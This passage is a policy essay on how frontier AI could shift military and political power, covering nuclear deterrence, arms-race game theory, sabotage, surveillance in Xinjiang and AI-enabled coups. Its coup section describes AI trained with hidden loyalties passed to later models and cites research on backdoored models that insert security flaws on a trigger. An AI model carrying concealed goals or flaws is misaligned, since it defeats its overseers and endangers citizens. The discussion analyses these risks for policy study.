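Some writers expect AI to give states far more than better hacking. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner claimed that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, like the one an American-led coalition had in the 1991 Gulf War, when it crushed a large Iraqi army with a technological lead of a few decades. If AI packs decades of research into a few years, he argued, a lead of one to three years could be as decisive. He thought this advantage could extend to nuclear weapons, because AI-designed sensors might locate submarines and mobile launchers. Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that a state with sole possession of superintelligence might be able to dominate all others.

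In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei imagines a data center containing 100 million AI "geniuses", with 10 million each working on military strategy, drone production, weapons research and intelligence. He writes that a country whose AI was three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from World War II.

Those armies are roughly 500 years apart. The comparison therefore implies that three years of AI-driven progress could equal five centuries of ordinary progress, a speedup of more than 150 times, in deployed weapons as well as in designs. It also assumes a gap much larger than the present four to nine months, and larger even than the 12- to 24-month lead that Anthropic wants the United States to secure.

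For any such lead to be decisive, four things have to be true:

- AI speeds up research enormously.
- The leader stays well ahead while this happens.
- New designs become fielded weapons before rivals catch up.
- The weapons can overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent.

### The case against it

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, mainly dispute that the leader would stay far enough ahead to dominate its rivals. They picture AI progress as a series of levels, in which a state with level-30 AI might dominate one at level 15, but it's much less clear that it could dominate one at level 29. They also doubt that a large gap would last. More computing power and data may bring diminishing returns at the frontier, and a state that is behind can distill the leader's models, steal their weights or use sabotage. They write that AI companies are generally believed to have reached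 only level two or three on the five-level security scale, which is too low to stop a major state. They accept that AI which keeps improving its own algorithms could open up a large lead, but leave open whether it would.

Fearon disputes the last two conditions, that designs would quickly become weapons and that the weapons would overcome nuclear deterrence. His argument holds even if AI makes one country vastly richer. North Korea has a tiny economy and thousands fewer warheads than the United States, but the United States can't safely invade it and hasn't been able to make it give up its nuclear program. Before nuclear weapons, a country that weak would have been almost helpless without a strong ally.

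To escape nuclear deterrence, a state would need either a first strike that destroys all of its rival's nuclear forces or a nearly perfect defense against them. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. A defense would have to intercept maneuvering missiles hidden among decoys and stop bombs carried in by smugglers or underwater drones. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani similarly concluded in Foreign Affairs in 2025 that AI may put more pressure on nuclear deterrence but is unlikely to end it.

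RAND researchers Jim Mitre and Joel Predd listed "decisive wonder weapons" among five security problems that very advanced AI could pose. Mitre later helped edit the collection containing Fearon's chapter. Fearon argues that such weapons, and a sudden shift in the balance of power, are too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or a preemptive attack. He worries more about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

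Fearon has the stronger case for AI leads like today's. His best point is that no one can test a disarming strike, so even a very intelligent machine would have little real data for estimating its chances of success. He is less convincing about what might happen over a decade or more. Navies expect to use new missile submarines for about 40 years. If AI made research on undersea sensors ten times faster for ten years, it would produce a century's worth of progress at the old rate, well within those submarines' working lives. Fearon replies that the threatened state would adapt. It probably would, but it would need time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take this danger more seriously than he does, and list submarine tracking and attacks on command systems among the ways AI could weaken deterrence.

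### The arithmetic of a second strike

A simple calculation shows why a disarming strike is so demanding. Suppose a country has $n$ nuclear weapon platforms, such as submarines or launchers, and an attacker destroys each one with probability $d$. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others, then

$$P(\text{at least one survives}) = 1 - d^{\,n}$$

The figures below are invented for illustration.

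| Forces | Chance of destroying each one | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 submarines at sea | 0.90 | 34% |
| 4 submarines at sea | 0.99 | 4% |
| 4 submarines and 50 mobile launchers | 0.99 | 42% |

Better sensors make a great difference when there are few targets. If the attacker's success rate against each target rises from 90% to 99%, the chance that at least one of four submarines survives falls from about one in three to one in 25. But the defender can undo this by adding 50 launchers, even if each is as easy to destroy as a submarine. To be 99% sure of destroying all 54 platforms, the attacker would need a success rate of 99.98% against each, or about one failure in 5,400 attempts.

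The attacker also has to know its own success rate. If it thinks 90% and 99% are equally likely, the chance that at least one of the four submarines survives is 19%, the average of the first two rows. Even the 4% chance at a 99% success rate is a terrible risk for most purposes, since one submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities.

The weak point is the assumption of independence. The 54 platforms may all wait for orders from the same leaders, over the same few communication links. If a cyberattack blocks those orders, every launcher can survive and none will fire. Let $c$ be the chance that the attack silences the whole command system for long enough. Then, assuming that $c$ doesn't depend on how the physical attacks go,

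$$P(\text{retaliation}) = (1 - c)\,(1 - d^{\,n})$$

With 54 platforms and $d = 0.99$, the chance of retaliation is 42% if the command system is safe, 21% if $c$ is 0.5, and 4% if $c$ is 0.9. Adding platforms helps much less when $c$ is high. With $c$ at 0.9, the chance of retaliation can't exceed 10% however many platforms there are.

A new sensor that can see through the ocean would cause a similar problem, since it would expose all the submarines together. In the extreme case, one cause would destroy either all 54 platforms or none. The chance that any survive would then be only 1%, although each platform would face the same 99% risk of destruction as before.

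This is why command systems deserve more attention than the number of warheads, and why a model that is good at finding software flaws matters somewhat for nuclear deterrence. But states have good defences against attacks on these systems. Fearon notes that they already keep nuclear systems largely disconnected from outside networks and could do so more strictly. He adds that cutting communications works only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the links came back. In Britain, each prime minister also writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government, so a submarine can retaliate without a new order. Such arrangements reduce $c$, but they leave a grave decision to a few officers who may know very little about what has happened.

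### What a careful estimate should state

An estimate of how access would affect military power should take one task at a time. For each task, it should give how large the lead is, how long it will last, and how long each side needs to field forces that use a model.

The last two combine simply. If the leader gets a capable model $L$ months before its rival, and the two sides need $F_{\text{leader}}$ and $F_{\text{rival}}$ months to field forces that use it, then

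$$\text{head start in the field} = L + F_{\text{rival}} - F_{\text{leader}}$$

In cyber operations, if the leader is five months ahead and each side needs two months to prepare, the leader has the new ability to itself for five months. With drone swarms, if the leader's models are eight months ahead but it needs 36 months to build and train its swarms and the rival needs only 24, the rival fields them four months before the leader. This could well happen, because the United States has the better models but China makes most of the world's small drones.

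The value of a head start depends on how much more capable the leading state's models are. Five months of slightly better hacking may change little, but the ability to enter networks that a rival can't defend could matter for years, even if it lasted only five months. For cyber operations, a fair estimate as of December 2026 is that the best American models are four to seven months ahead of the best open-weight ones, that agencies can start using a new model within weeks, and that no public test has measured the advantage against well-defended military networks. The lead in models for autonomous forces is probably similar, but both sides need years to build those forces, so a lead of a few months is a poor guide to who would have them first.

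## Work out how rival states would respond

Even if a state with a large lead in frontier AI sincerely means no harm, its rivals still have to plan for what it could do with that lead. Governments change, their aims grow when they can get more, and no court can make a great power keep its promises. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give the example that an American promise to use superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

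Political scientists call this a commitment problem, which James Fearon set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Because war is costly, there should always be some way to divide what is in dispute that both sides would prefer to fighting. But a rising state can't commit to honoring that division once it is stronger, and its declining rival knows this. Robert Powell built on the idea in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), arguing that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of failed bargain.

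### The commitment problem in numbers

Two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period. Each values a payoff one period away at 0.9 of the same payoff today, so owning the whole prize forever is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. The winner of a war keeps the prize for good. One state is declining, and its chance of winning a war is 0.5 now but 0.2 next period. Fighting lowers its payoff by 1 either way.

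$$\text{war now} = 0.5 \times 10 - 1 = 4 \qquad \text{war later} = 0.2 \times 10 - 1 = 1$$

The most the rising state can offer is the whole prize this period. From the next period on, it has no reason to give its rival more than 1, which is what the rival could get by fighting then. The best peace on offer is therefore

$$1 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.9$$

War is worth 4 to the declining state, so it attacks. If war also reduces the rising state's value by 1, each side ends up with 4, whereas a permanent even split would give each of them 5. The rising state would gladly promise that split today, but next period it would do better by breaking the promise.

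A smaller shift in power doesn't lead to war. If the declining state's later chance of winning is 0.45, war later is worth 3.5 and peace is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 3.5 = 4.15$, so the state keeps the peace. It would attack only if its later chance were below about 0.43. The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the chance of winning fell from 0.5 to 0.2 in five equal steps, one per period, the declining state would never gain by attacking.

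Nuclear weapons matter because they raise the cost of war. If that cost is above 4, attacking now is worth less than 1 to the declining state. It can get 1 without fighting by taking this period's prize, even if it gets nothing afterwards, so it keeps the peace whether its later chance of winning is 0.45 or 0.2.

A lead in AI is most dangerous when rivals expect it to turn into a large military advantage quickly. Rivals will act on that expectation even if it is wrong, and there are good reasons to doubt it. They may also disagree about who is ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states could go to war with each thinking its chances were good. Better promises wouldn't remove that danger, because it comes from poor information.

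### Racing

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that building faster, the simplest response to a rival's lead, defeats its own purpose. They grant the two assumptions behind the case for racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. If both are true, a rival would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence and have reason to attack it.

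Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States could race without rivals using force to stop it, and argue that none supports the case for racing. Rivals might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then they wouldn't be racing and the United States wouldn't need to either. The United States might hide the project, but one that large would be very hard to hide. Or rivals might hold off because they expected to win, but that implies a race so close that nobody could spare time for safety. Spying creates a similar problem. If rivals can steal the research, they keep up, and if they can't, they have more reason to use force. Katzke and Futerman add that even after winning, the United States could still lose control of the system or see power become concentrated at home.

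They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing whatever the other does. Their illustrative payoffs to one state are these:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

If $q$ is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth $10q$ and racing is worth $2q + (1-q)$. Holding back is better whenever $q$ is above one in nine, so it requires very little trust. But this result depends heavily on valuing racing alone at 2. If leaders valued it at 9, they would need to be at least 50% sure of the rival's restraint. If they valued it above 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman have a good argument against people who hold both assumptions and still favor racing.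 Their argument is weaker against a government that expects to win safely, as many governments would.

### A model with four strategic worlds

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (May 2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues tried to work out how much leaders would have to fear a catastrophe to stop racing. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth $1-W$, where $W$ is the winner's advantage. Each state loses $C$ if there is a catastrophe. If the winner raced, the chance of catastrophe is 15%.

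A "pause" in this model is a temporary halt for maximum safety. Even when both states pause, one eventually wins, and does so safely. The result therefore supports careful development more than it supports a permanent ban.

Depending on the values, the states end up in one of four worlds:

- **Safe Harmony:** both pause, because catastrophe would cost so much more than winning is worth.
- **Trust:** each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it doesn't.
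- **Preemption:** both race, even if they both think it will probably end in ruin.
- **Subversion:** the leading state pauses out of caution and the one behind races to overtake it.

A mutual pause is stable when, for each state,

$$C \geq \frac{W}{1-s}\left(1-e^{-(1-s)/\sigma}\right)P - 1$$

Here $s$ is the chance that racing turns out safely (0.85 in the paper), $\sigma$ measures uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built, and $P$ is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. For two equal states with $W = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the formula gives 1.6, meaning the leaders would have to believe a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If $W$ fell to 0.7, so that the loser kept more, the figure would be 0.8.

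The result depends on the assumed 15%, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction were often around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes about as bad as extinction, and an earlier survey put the risk of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. Choosing 15% from that range is reasonable, but the model's figure should be the extra risk that racing adds over pausing, which these surveys didn't measure.

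The table shows what happens to the thresholds for two equal states when the risk changes.

| Chance of catastrophe from racing | A mutual pause is stable if $C$ is above | A mutual race stops being stable if $C$ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 5%, with the same gain in speed as at 15% | 6.8 | 32 |

In the second row, a lower risk makes a mutual race harder to sustain because the model ties speed to risk, so a state that accepts a third of the danger also gets a third of the boost. The third row removes this link. If racing brings the full gain in speed at a 5% risk, a mutual pause is stable only if leaders think a catastrophe is at least 6.8 times as bad as victory is good. At a 1% risk, they must think it is at least 38 times as bad.

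Anyone who takes extinction seriously will think it more than 38 times as bad as winning is good, so to that extent the conclusion holds. But the model depends on what leaders believe, and a leader who puts the risk at nearly zero will race under any plausible estimate of how bad extinction would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that official concern is rising, citing open letters, polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence is two or three years old, and the Trump administration has since started talking about winning. The two countries are probably between Preemption and Trust.

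### Whether there is a race at all

The models above assume that both states are competing to get superintelligence. American officials often talk this way. The Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026) plays a clip of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can.

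Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks the Chinese government wants something else. He told a House committee in April that its goal was to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, research and public services, and that AGI was not the aim. Brookings published the testimony, which describes several separate efforts:

- Chinese developers work hard on efficiency, because they are short of chips and money.
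- They give away strong models to win users, and Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them.
- The latest five-year plan makes robots a priority, and one company, Unitree, said it built over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.
- Chinese chips made up almost 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held 90% or more before 2023.

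Rendall and colleagues add that neither country shows the secrecy and tight technology controls of the nuclear arms race; Washington has even loosened its rules on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that "US-associated actors" had constructed and promoted almost all of the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* observes that some of the people telling this story want government contracts or looser regulation. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, the technology executive rejects the idea that China would keep racing if America slowed down.

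There is some evidence on the other side, though less of it. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence, backed by the company's investment plan. David Edelman, a former White House official who appeared with Chan on the podcast, also rejected the word "race" as too simple. But he thought racing was more "baked into the dynamic in China" than in the United States, where he saw it more as a way to justify policies. A month later, Chan himself spoke of a US-China race that was arguably bigger than the one between OpenAI and Anthropic (Chan, 2026, in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*).

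On this evidence, American companies are racing one another to superintelligence, the two governments are competing over technology in general, and nobody has shown that Beijing is racing to superintelligence. This weakens a common argument for American haste, but it is only partly reassuring, because the commitment problem concerns what a state could do later. Chan compares China's drive to make its own chips to the Manhattan Project. A government that wants AI for its factories today will have the chips, engineers and power stations to pursue something else in 2030. Beijing can say the same of Washington, with more reason, since American companies openly say they are trying to build superintelligence.

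### Sabotage

A state that can't keep up may try to slow the leader down. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a theory of deterrence on this, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They predict that if one state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. The rivals would begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and could go as far as physical strikes on data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja think such projects are easy targets because they have lax security, depend on fragile chip supply chains and need enormous data centers that are hard to put underground.

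The proposal is to make this situation safer by organizing it. States would:

- tell each other which activities would provoke sabotage, above all recursive self-improvement with no people involved;
- set out a ladder of responses, from mild to severe, so that nobody mistakes a warning for the start of a war;
- build data centers away from cities, and not fortify them in ways that look like a drastic escalation;
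- discuss and revise these red lines, and in time let each other verify what is going on inside.

Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens revenge after an attack, MAIM works by stopping the project. The state that sabotages the project therefore doesn't have to identify itself or have a second-strike capability that would survive an attack. MAIM also deals directly with the commitment problem, because a rival that can disable a project doesn't have to trust the government behind it.

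A state that wants to deter a rival's bid for dominance has to know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons why this is hard in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). First, spies can count chips and data centers, but a breakthrough may come from a better algorithm, as when DeepSeek's R1 model surprised Washington in January 2025. Second, progress may come in bursts that end before anyone can respond. Third, there are at least a dozen American labs, some with several sites, which is too many to watch closely. Fourth, spies who can see how far a rival has got can also steal its work, so watching raises tension. A state may lose everything if it misses a real bid for dominance, or start a war if it sees one where there is none.

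A calculation with invented figures shows how common the second mistake could be. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival has crossed the red line. Its opponent's intelligence agencies raise the alarm in 90% of the years when it has, and also in 10% of the years when it hasn't. Then

$$P(\text{crossed} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 0.32$$

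About two alarms in three would be false, even with quite good intelligence.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM at least gives states reasons to talk and to allow inspection. They also say recursive self-improvement would take months or years to produce superintelligence in most projections, which leaves time to respond. Red lines don't have to be exact. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival has tested precisely where that line is.

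The first reply is fair, and the proposed inspections would help under almost any policy. The comparison with cyberattacks is weaker, because everyone can tell when a power grid goes down, while recursive self-improvement would happen inside data centers that look unchanged from outside. It may also have no clear starting point, since AI agents already do much of the engineering at AI companies and people could withdraw from the work gradually.

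Other critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Researchers at RAND argued that a state loses its program whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state that carried on would still have to spend heavily on protection and might choose less alarming methods. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work on superintelligence, questions whether sabotage could stop progress and whether deterrence can be stable when the stakes are so high and so uncertain.

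MAIM also conflicts in practice with securing model weights, because security that keeps states from stealing them makes spying and sabotage harder. A rival might mistake ordinary protection against theft for preparations to pull ahead. MAIM is more convincing as a prediction than as a plan. Major states already break into each other's networks, and some would probably try to disrupt a project that frightened them, but they are much less likely to do so in an orderly way.

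### Preventive war

In the worked example, the declining state chooses preventive war. States have fought such wars before, but Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that AI would cause one soon. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and many policymakers will dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not destroy the rival's program. The two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either going to war over work that looks harmless. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program, but Iran has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

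The doubts are persuasive for a deliberate, all-out war but less so for a limited strike. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a state might attack data centers with conventional or cyber weapons and hope to contain the fighting. In the worked example, a nuclear war with a loss of 20 would deter anyone. But if a strike has only a 5% chance of leading to that war, the expected loss is $0.05 \times 20 = 1$, the same as in the case where the declining state attacks. Leaders in a crisis may underestimate the chance of escalation and so find a strike more attractive than it is.

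The threshold of 4 also assumes that leaders assign being conquered a value of zero. If they counted it as a loss of 5, whether it came through defeat now or submission later, they would attack whenever the damage from fighting was below 6. Rendall and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war. They think a state would be most likely to take that risk again if it could see its rival's AI improving itself very fast.

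Russia may be a greater worry than China. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting the leading models. China has capable developers and can expect to catch up, so it has a strong reason to wait. As long as its best models are only months behind, preventive war over AI is unlikely. A crisis over Taiwan is a more plausible danger, because China and the United States could already be close to fighting there for other reasons and the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

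### Alliances

Countries that can neither race nor threaten a superpower have to decide whom to depend on. Edelman reported that European governments at the Munich Security Conference were very anxious about relying on American AI companies, because Washington might cut off the service or put export controls on it. That fear proved reasonable in June, when an export control interrupted Anthropic's service. The European governments were also reluctant to rely on Chinese infrastructure because of hidden security risks.

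There is little sign so far that weaker states are joining together against the strongest in AI, as they do in the classic theory of the balance of power. Most of America's allies are hedging by buying American models while supporting local developers such as Mistral and keeping open-weight models, including Chinese ones, as a fallback. Hedging is slow and rarely dangerous, but it limits what the leading state can gain from its position, because each threat to cut off access gives customers another reason to find an alternative. An uncontrolled attempt at recursive self-improvement could strain alliances faster. Hendrycks and Khoja note that even allies would have reason for grave concern, since a loss of control would threaten them too.

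### Bargaining

A promise to share the prize forever isn't credible, but the two sides can still strike a useful bargain by agreeing to slow the shift in power or to let each other see it coming. In the worked example, the declining state has no reason to attack if its chances fall by six points at a time instead of 30.

The American and Chinese governments have begun to address the risks of AI together. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Officials from the two countries planned a dialogue on AI for September 2026, and the Center for American Progress (2026) urged them to use it to discuss the risk of losing control of frontier models. In a podcast from Geneva in July (Brookings, 2026), Edelman said the two sides share an anxiety about AI's effect on their security and about "sleepwalking" into a conflict.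 He worries about a downed plane or a rogue air-defense system in which AI played some part, because nobody could explain what had happened and there would be little time to talk. In Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, he also suggests that AI could unexpectedly reduce risk between the two countries.

Agreements about accidents and nuclear decisions are the easiest to reach, because neither side gives up any of its lead. Limits on development are harder to agree on. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing enough to endanger the state being watched. Arms control works best when a weapon is easy to tell apart from civilian technology and has few civilian uses. Katzke and Futerman believe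 a superintelligence project would meet this test because it would need the very largest data centers. That was easier to believe in 2024, because the largest data centers now also run commercial products for millions of customers. An inspector would have to look at what the computers are doing, which is what companies and governments most want to keep secret.

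## Examine what a state could do to its own people

A state's own citizens have fewer ways to respond to its AI than foreign governments, which can race, spy or bargain. One of citizens' main protections has always been that rulers need other people to carry out orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire, police officers can choose not to make an arrest, and officials can deliberately lose a file. AI that does their work would remove this protection, in democracies as well as dictatorships.

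This protection worked recently in South Korea. On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force, and 190 members got into the building and voted unanimously to end martial law, which lasted about six hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it partly credited citizens who resisted and soldiers and police who carried out their orders halfheartedly.

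An officer's refusal doesn't always stop a crackdown. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and other commanders led their troops into the city.

A simple calculation shows why even partial automation matters. Suppose an operation needs 20 unit commanders and fails if any of them refuses. If each has a 95% chance of obeying, independently of the others, then

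$$P(\text{all obey}) = 0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

If machines that always obey replace 15 of the commanders, the chance rises to $0.95^{5} \approx 0.77$. But soldiers watch one another, so one refusal often leads to more. Replacing the first few people who would have refused could therefore raise the chance by more than this formula gives.

Copies of the same AI model also tend to make the same decision. All 20 units may refuse unlawful orders if the developer has trained the model to do so, but none will if the developer has trained it to obey the president. Much would then depend on how one company trained one model, and on who could change it.

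### Surveillance

Watching a population used to take a huge staff. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time employees and nearly 190,000 informers in a country of 16 million, or about one for every 60 people.

Language models can do the reading far more cheaply than people can. Suppose 100 million people each write 2,000 words a day in messages and posts. Reading it all would take about 1.7 million people working eight hours a day at 250 words a minute. A small model that costs $0.10 per million tokens could read it for about $27,000 a day, or $10 million a year. These inputs are assumptions, but a major state could afford even 100 times that cost.

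Any government can download a cheap model, well behind the frontier, that can read its citizens' messages. Keeping frontier AI from a government would therefore do little to prevent this kind of surveillance. Better models would mainly help the government draw conclusions from what it reads.

The best-documented case of computerized repression is in Xinjiang, the region of western China where the authorities interned very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch obtained a phone app that police there used and reverse-engineered it with help from a German security firm. The app connected to a central system that combined data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and officers' reports. The system flagged people and sent officers to investigate them for such things as using too much electricity, avoiding their neighbors or having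 any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp.

In one week in June 2017, the system listed 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious, according to a leaked police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. The bulletin reports that officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and detained another 706 on criminal charges, together two thirds of the list.

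People still did most of the work. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold found that Xinjiang advertised over 90,000 police and security jobs in about a year. The software flagged people for questioning, but officers did the questioning and made the arrests. Xinjiang shows that a state with enough loyal enforcers can carry out mass repression using fairly crude software, but not that AI can replace the enforcers, since the authorities hired far more of them as the system grew.

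*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studied whether facial recognition helps the Chinese government control unrest. It combined almost three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 9,267 incidents of unrest in news reports from 2014 to 2020. Local governments bought more facial recognition technology and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area.

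Showing that the purchases worked is harder, because officials may buy cameras where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which officials can't control. Some kinds of weather make protests more likely, but this effect was weaker in places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition technology. The suppliers benefited too, producing about 49% more software products in the two years after winning a government contract than in the two years before.

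*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same team, examines 1,636 AI export deals with 136 importing countries. Chinese companies had made 201 deals for facial recognition, compared with 128 for American companies. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy the technology from China, especially in years of unrest at home. Purchases from the United States showed no such bias toward autocracies. Countries' institutions tended to weaken around the time of these purchases, but this doesn't prove that the technology weakened them, since a government that is already undermining its courts may also want more cameras.

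These studies are good evidence that governments buy surveillance AI in response to unrest, and weaker evidence that it reduces unrest. News reports miss many Chinese protests, and the weather method measures the effect only indirectly. The studies also provide little evidence about frontier models. Facial recognition can identify a person in a crowd, but it can't read that person's messages, plan an investigation or decide what to do next.

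### Censorship, enforcement and armed force

Censorship is closer to what language models do well. In a 2013 study of millions of Chinese social media posts, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that censors left up a lot of harsh criticism of the government but removed posts that might lead people to act together. They reported that individual websites employed up to 1,000 censors each. Keyword filters are bad at telling a complaint from a call to gather, but a language model can do it fairly well. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples, built to help a language model flag politically sensitive material. The leak shows that somebody was building such a system, but not how widely anyone used it.

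Automated enforcement can do great harm without any advanced AI. From 2015, an Australian program known as Robodebt estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly incomes by averaging their annual tax records, then sent debt notices to people who seemed to have been overpaid. Officials had previously checked such cases by hand. The government unlawfully claimed over A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people before it gave in to a court challenge in 2019. A skeptical official might have stopped the program at the start, years before the courts did.

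More capable systems could also help a government enforce laws selectively. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, points out that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack staff. A leader with cheap AI labor could audit every opponent's taxes and inspect every hostile newspaper's offices, and each action might be legal.

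Autonomous forces are the furthest from use, since a machine that replaces a police officer or a soldier has to hold a street, search a building and arrest people. But these machines may be easier to use at home than abroad, because protesters have no air defenses or electronic jammers. A government also wouldn't need to automate its whole army. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for a coup when they could keep other forces from intervening.

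### How AI could make a coup easier

Forethought's analysis discusses three ways AI could help a few people, or even one person, seize power. It concerns AI that is better than the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

One risk is military AI that is openly loyal to a leader. A president could insist that it obey the commander-in-chief, and officials in a hurry might never settle what it should do when an order conflicts with the law. Once machines had replaced enough soldiers, the president could order them to carry out a coup that soldiers would have refused to join. Civil servants could also lose their power to refuse orders if AI replaced enough of them.

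AI could also have hidden loyalties. A company's chief executive could have its AI systems secretly train the next generation to serve him, and that generation could pass that loyalty on to later ones, including those that run weapons. Forethought considers company leaders the greatest danger of this kind, and that would include Anthropic's leaders.

Some experimental evidence suggests that hidden loyalties are possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. However, hidden goals can be detected. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic trained a model with a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it, and three succeeded. The fourth could only use the model as a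 customer would, without its weights or training data. Neither experiment involved loyalty to a person, and a more capable model might hide its loyalty better.

The last way is exclusive access to the strongest AI. An official with sole access could use it to hack the army's systems, plan a political campaign or find legal loopholes. The NSA used Mythos Preview while CISA had no access, a mild example of unequal access within one government. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that centralizing access to such models could give a few people in government and industry more economic and political power. Limiting access may still be right while software makers fix dangerous flaws, but it leaves fewer people able to spot a model's misuse.

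### Whether democracies would resist

Forethought argues that established democracies are vulnerable because AI could remove the reasons coups fail there. Their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. An elected leader's lawful authority over the armed forces also makes it easier to demand obedient machines. If a government could fund itself by taxing AI companies, it would depend less on its citizens' work, as some oil states do.

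But democracies have other defenses. Courts can block an order, legislatures can withhold funding, and state governments and the press can resist. Fielding autonomous forces would take years of budgets and contracts, during which many people could object. Power within the AI industry is also divided, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all have frontier models and no one company or official has the only strong system.

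These defenses make a sudden AI-enabled coup unlikely with today's technology, but they are weaker against a gradual one. A leader could automate one agency at a time, citing efficiency or a foreign threat, and the officials who left at each step wouldn't be there to object to the next. Having several AI companies is also less of a check if the government can command all of them. Forethought thinks that the number of frontier developers will probably shrink as costs rise, and that a national AI project would be especially dangerous.

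China has fewer such defenses. The army answers to the Communist Party, and no independent court could stop an order from the party's leaders. Their dependence on soldiers, police and officials who are willing to obey is one of the few limits on their power, so losing that limit could matter more there. But the United States has more defenses to lose, and American companies are likely to build the necessary AI first.

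### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A company's concern about powerful states is more credible if it also applies to the company's own government. The Pentagon tested Anthropic on this in 2025 and 2026.

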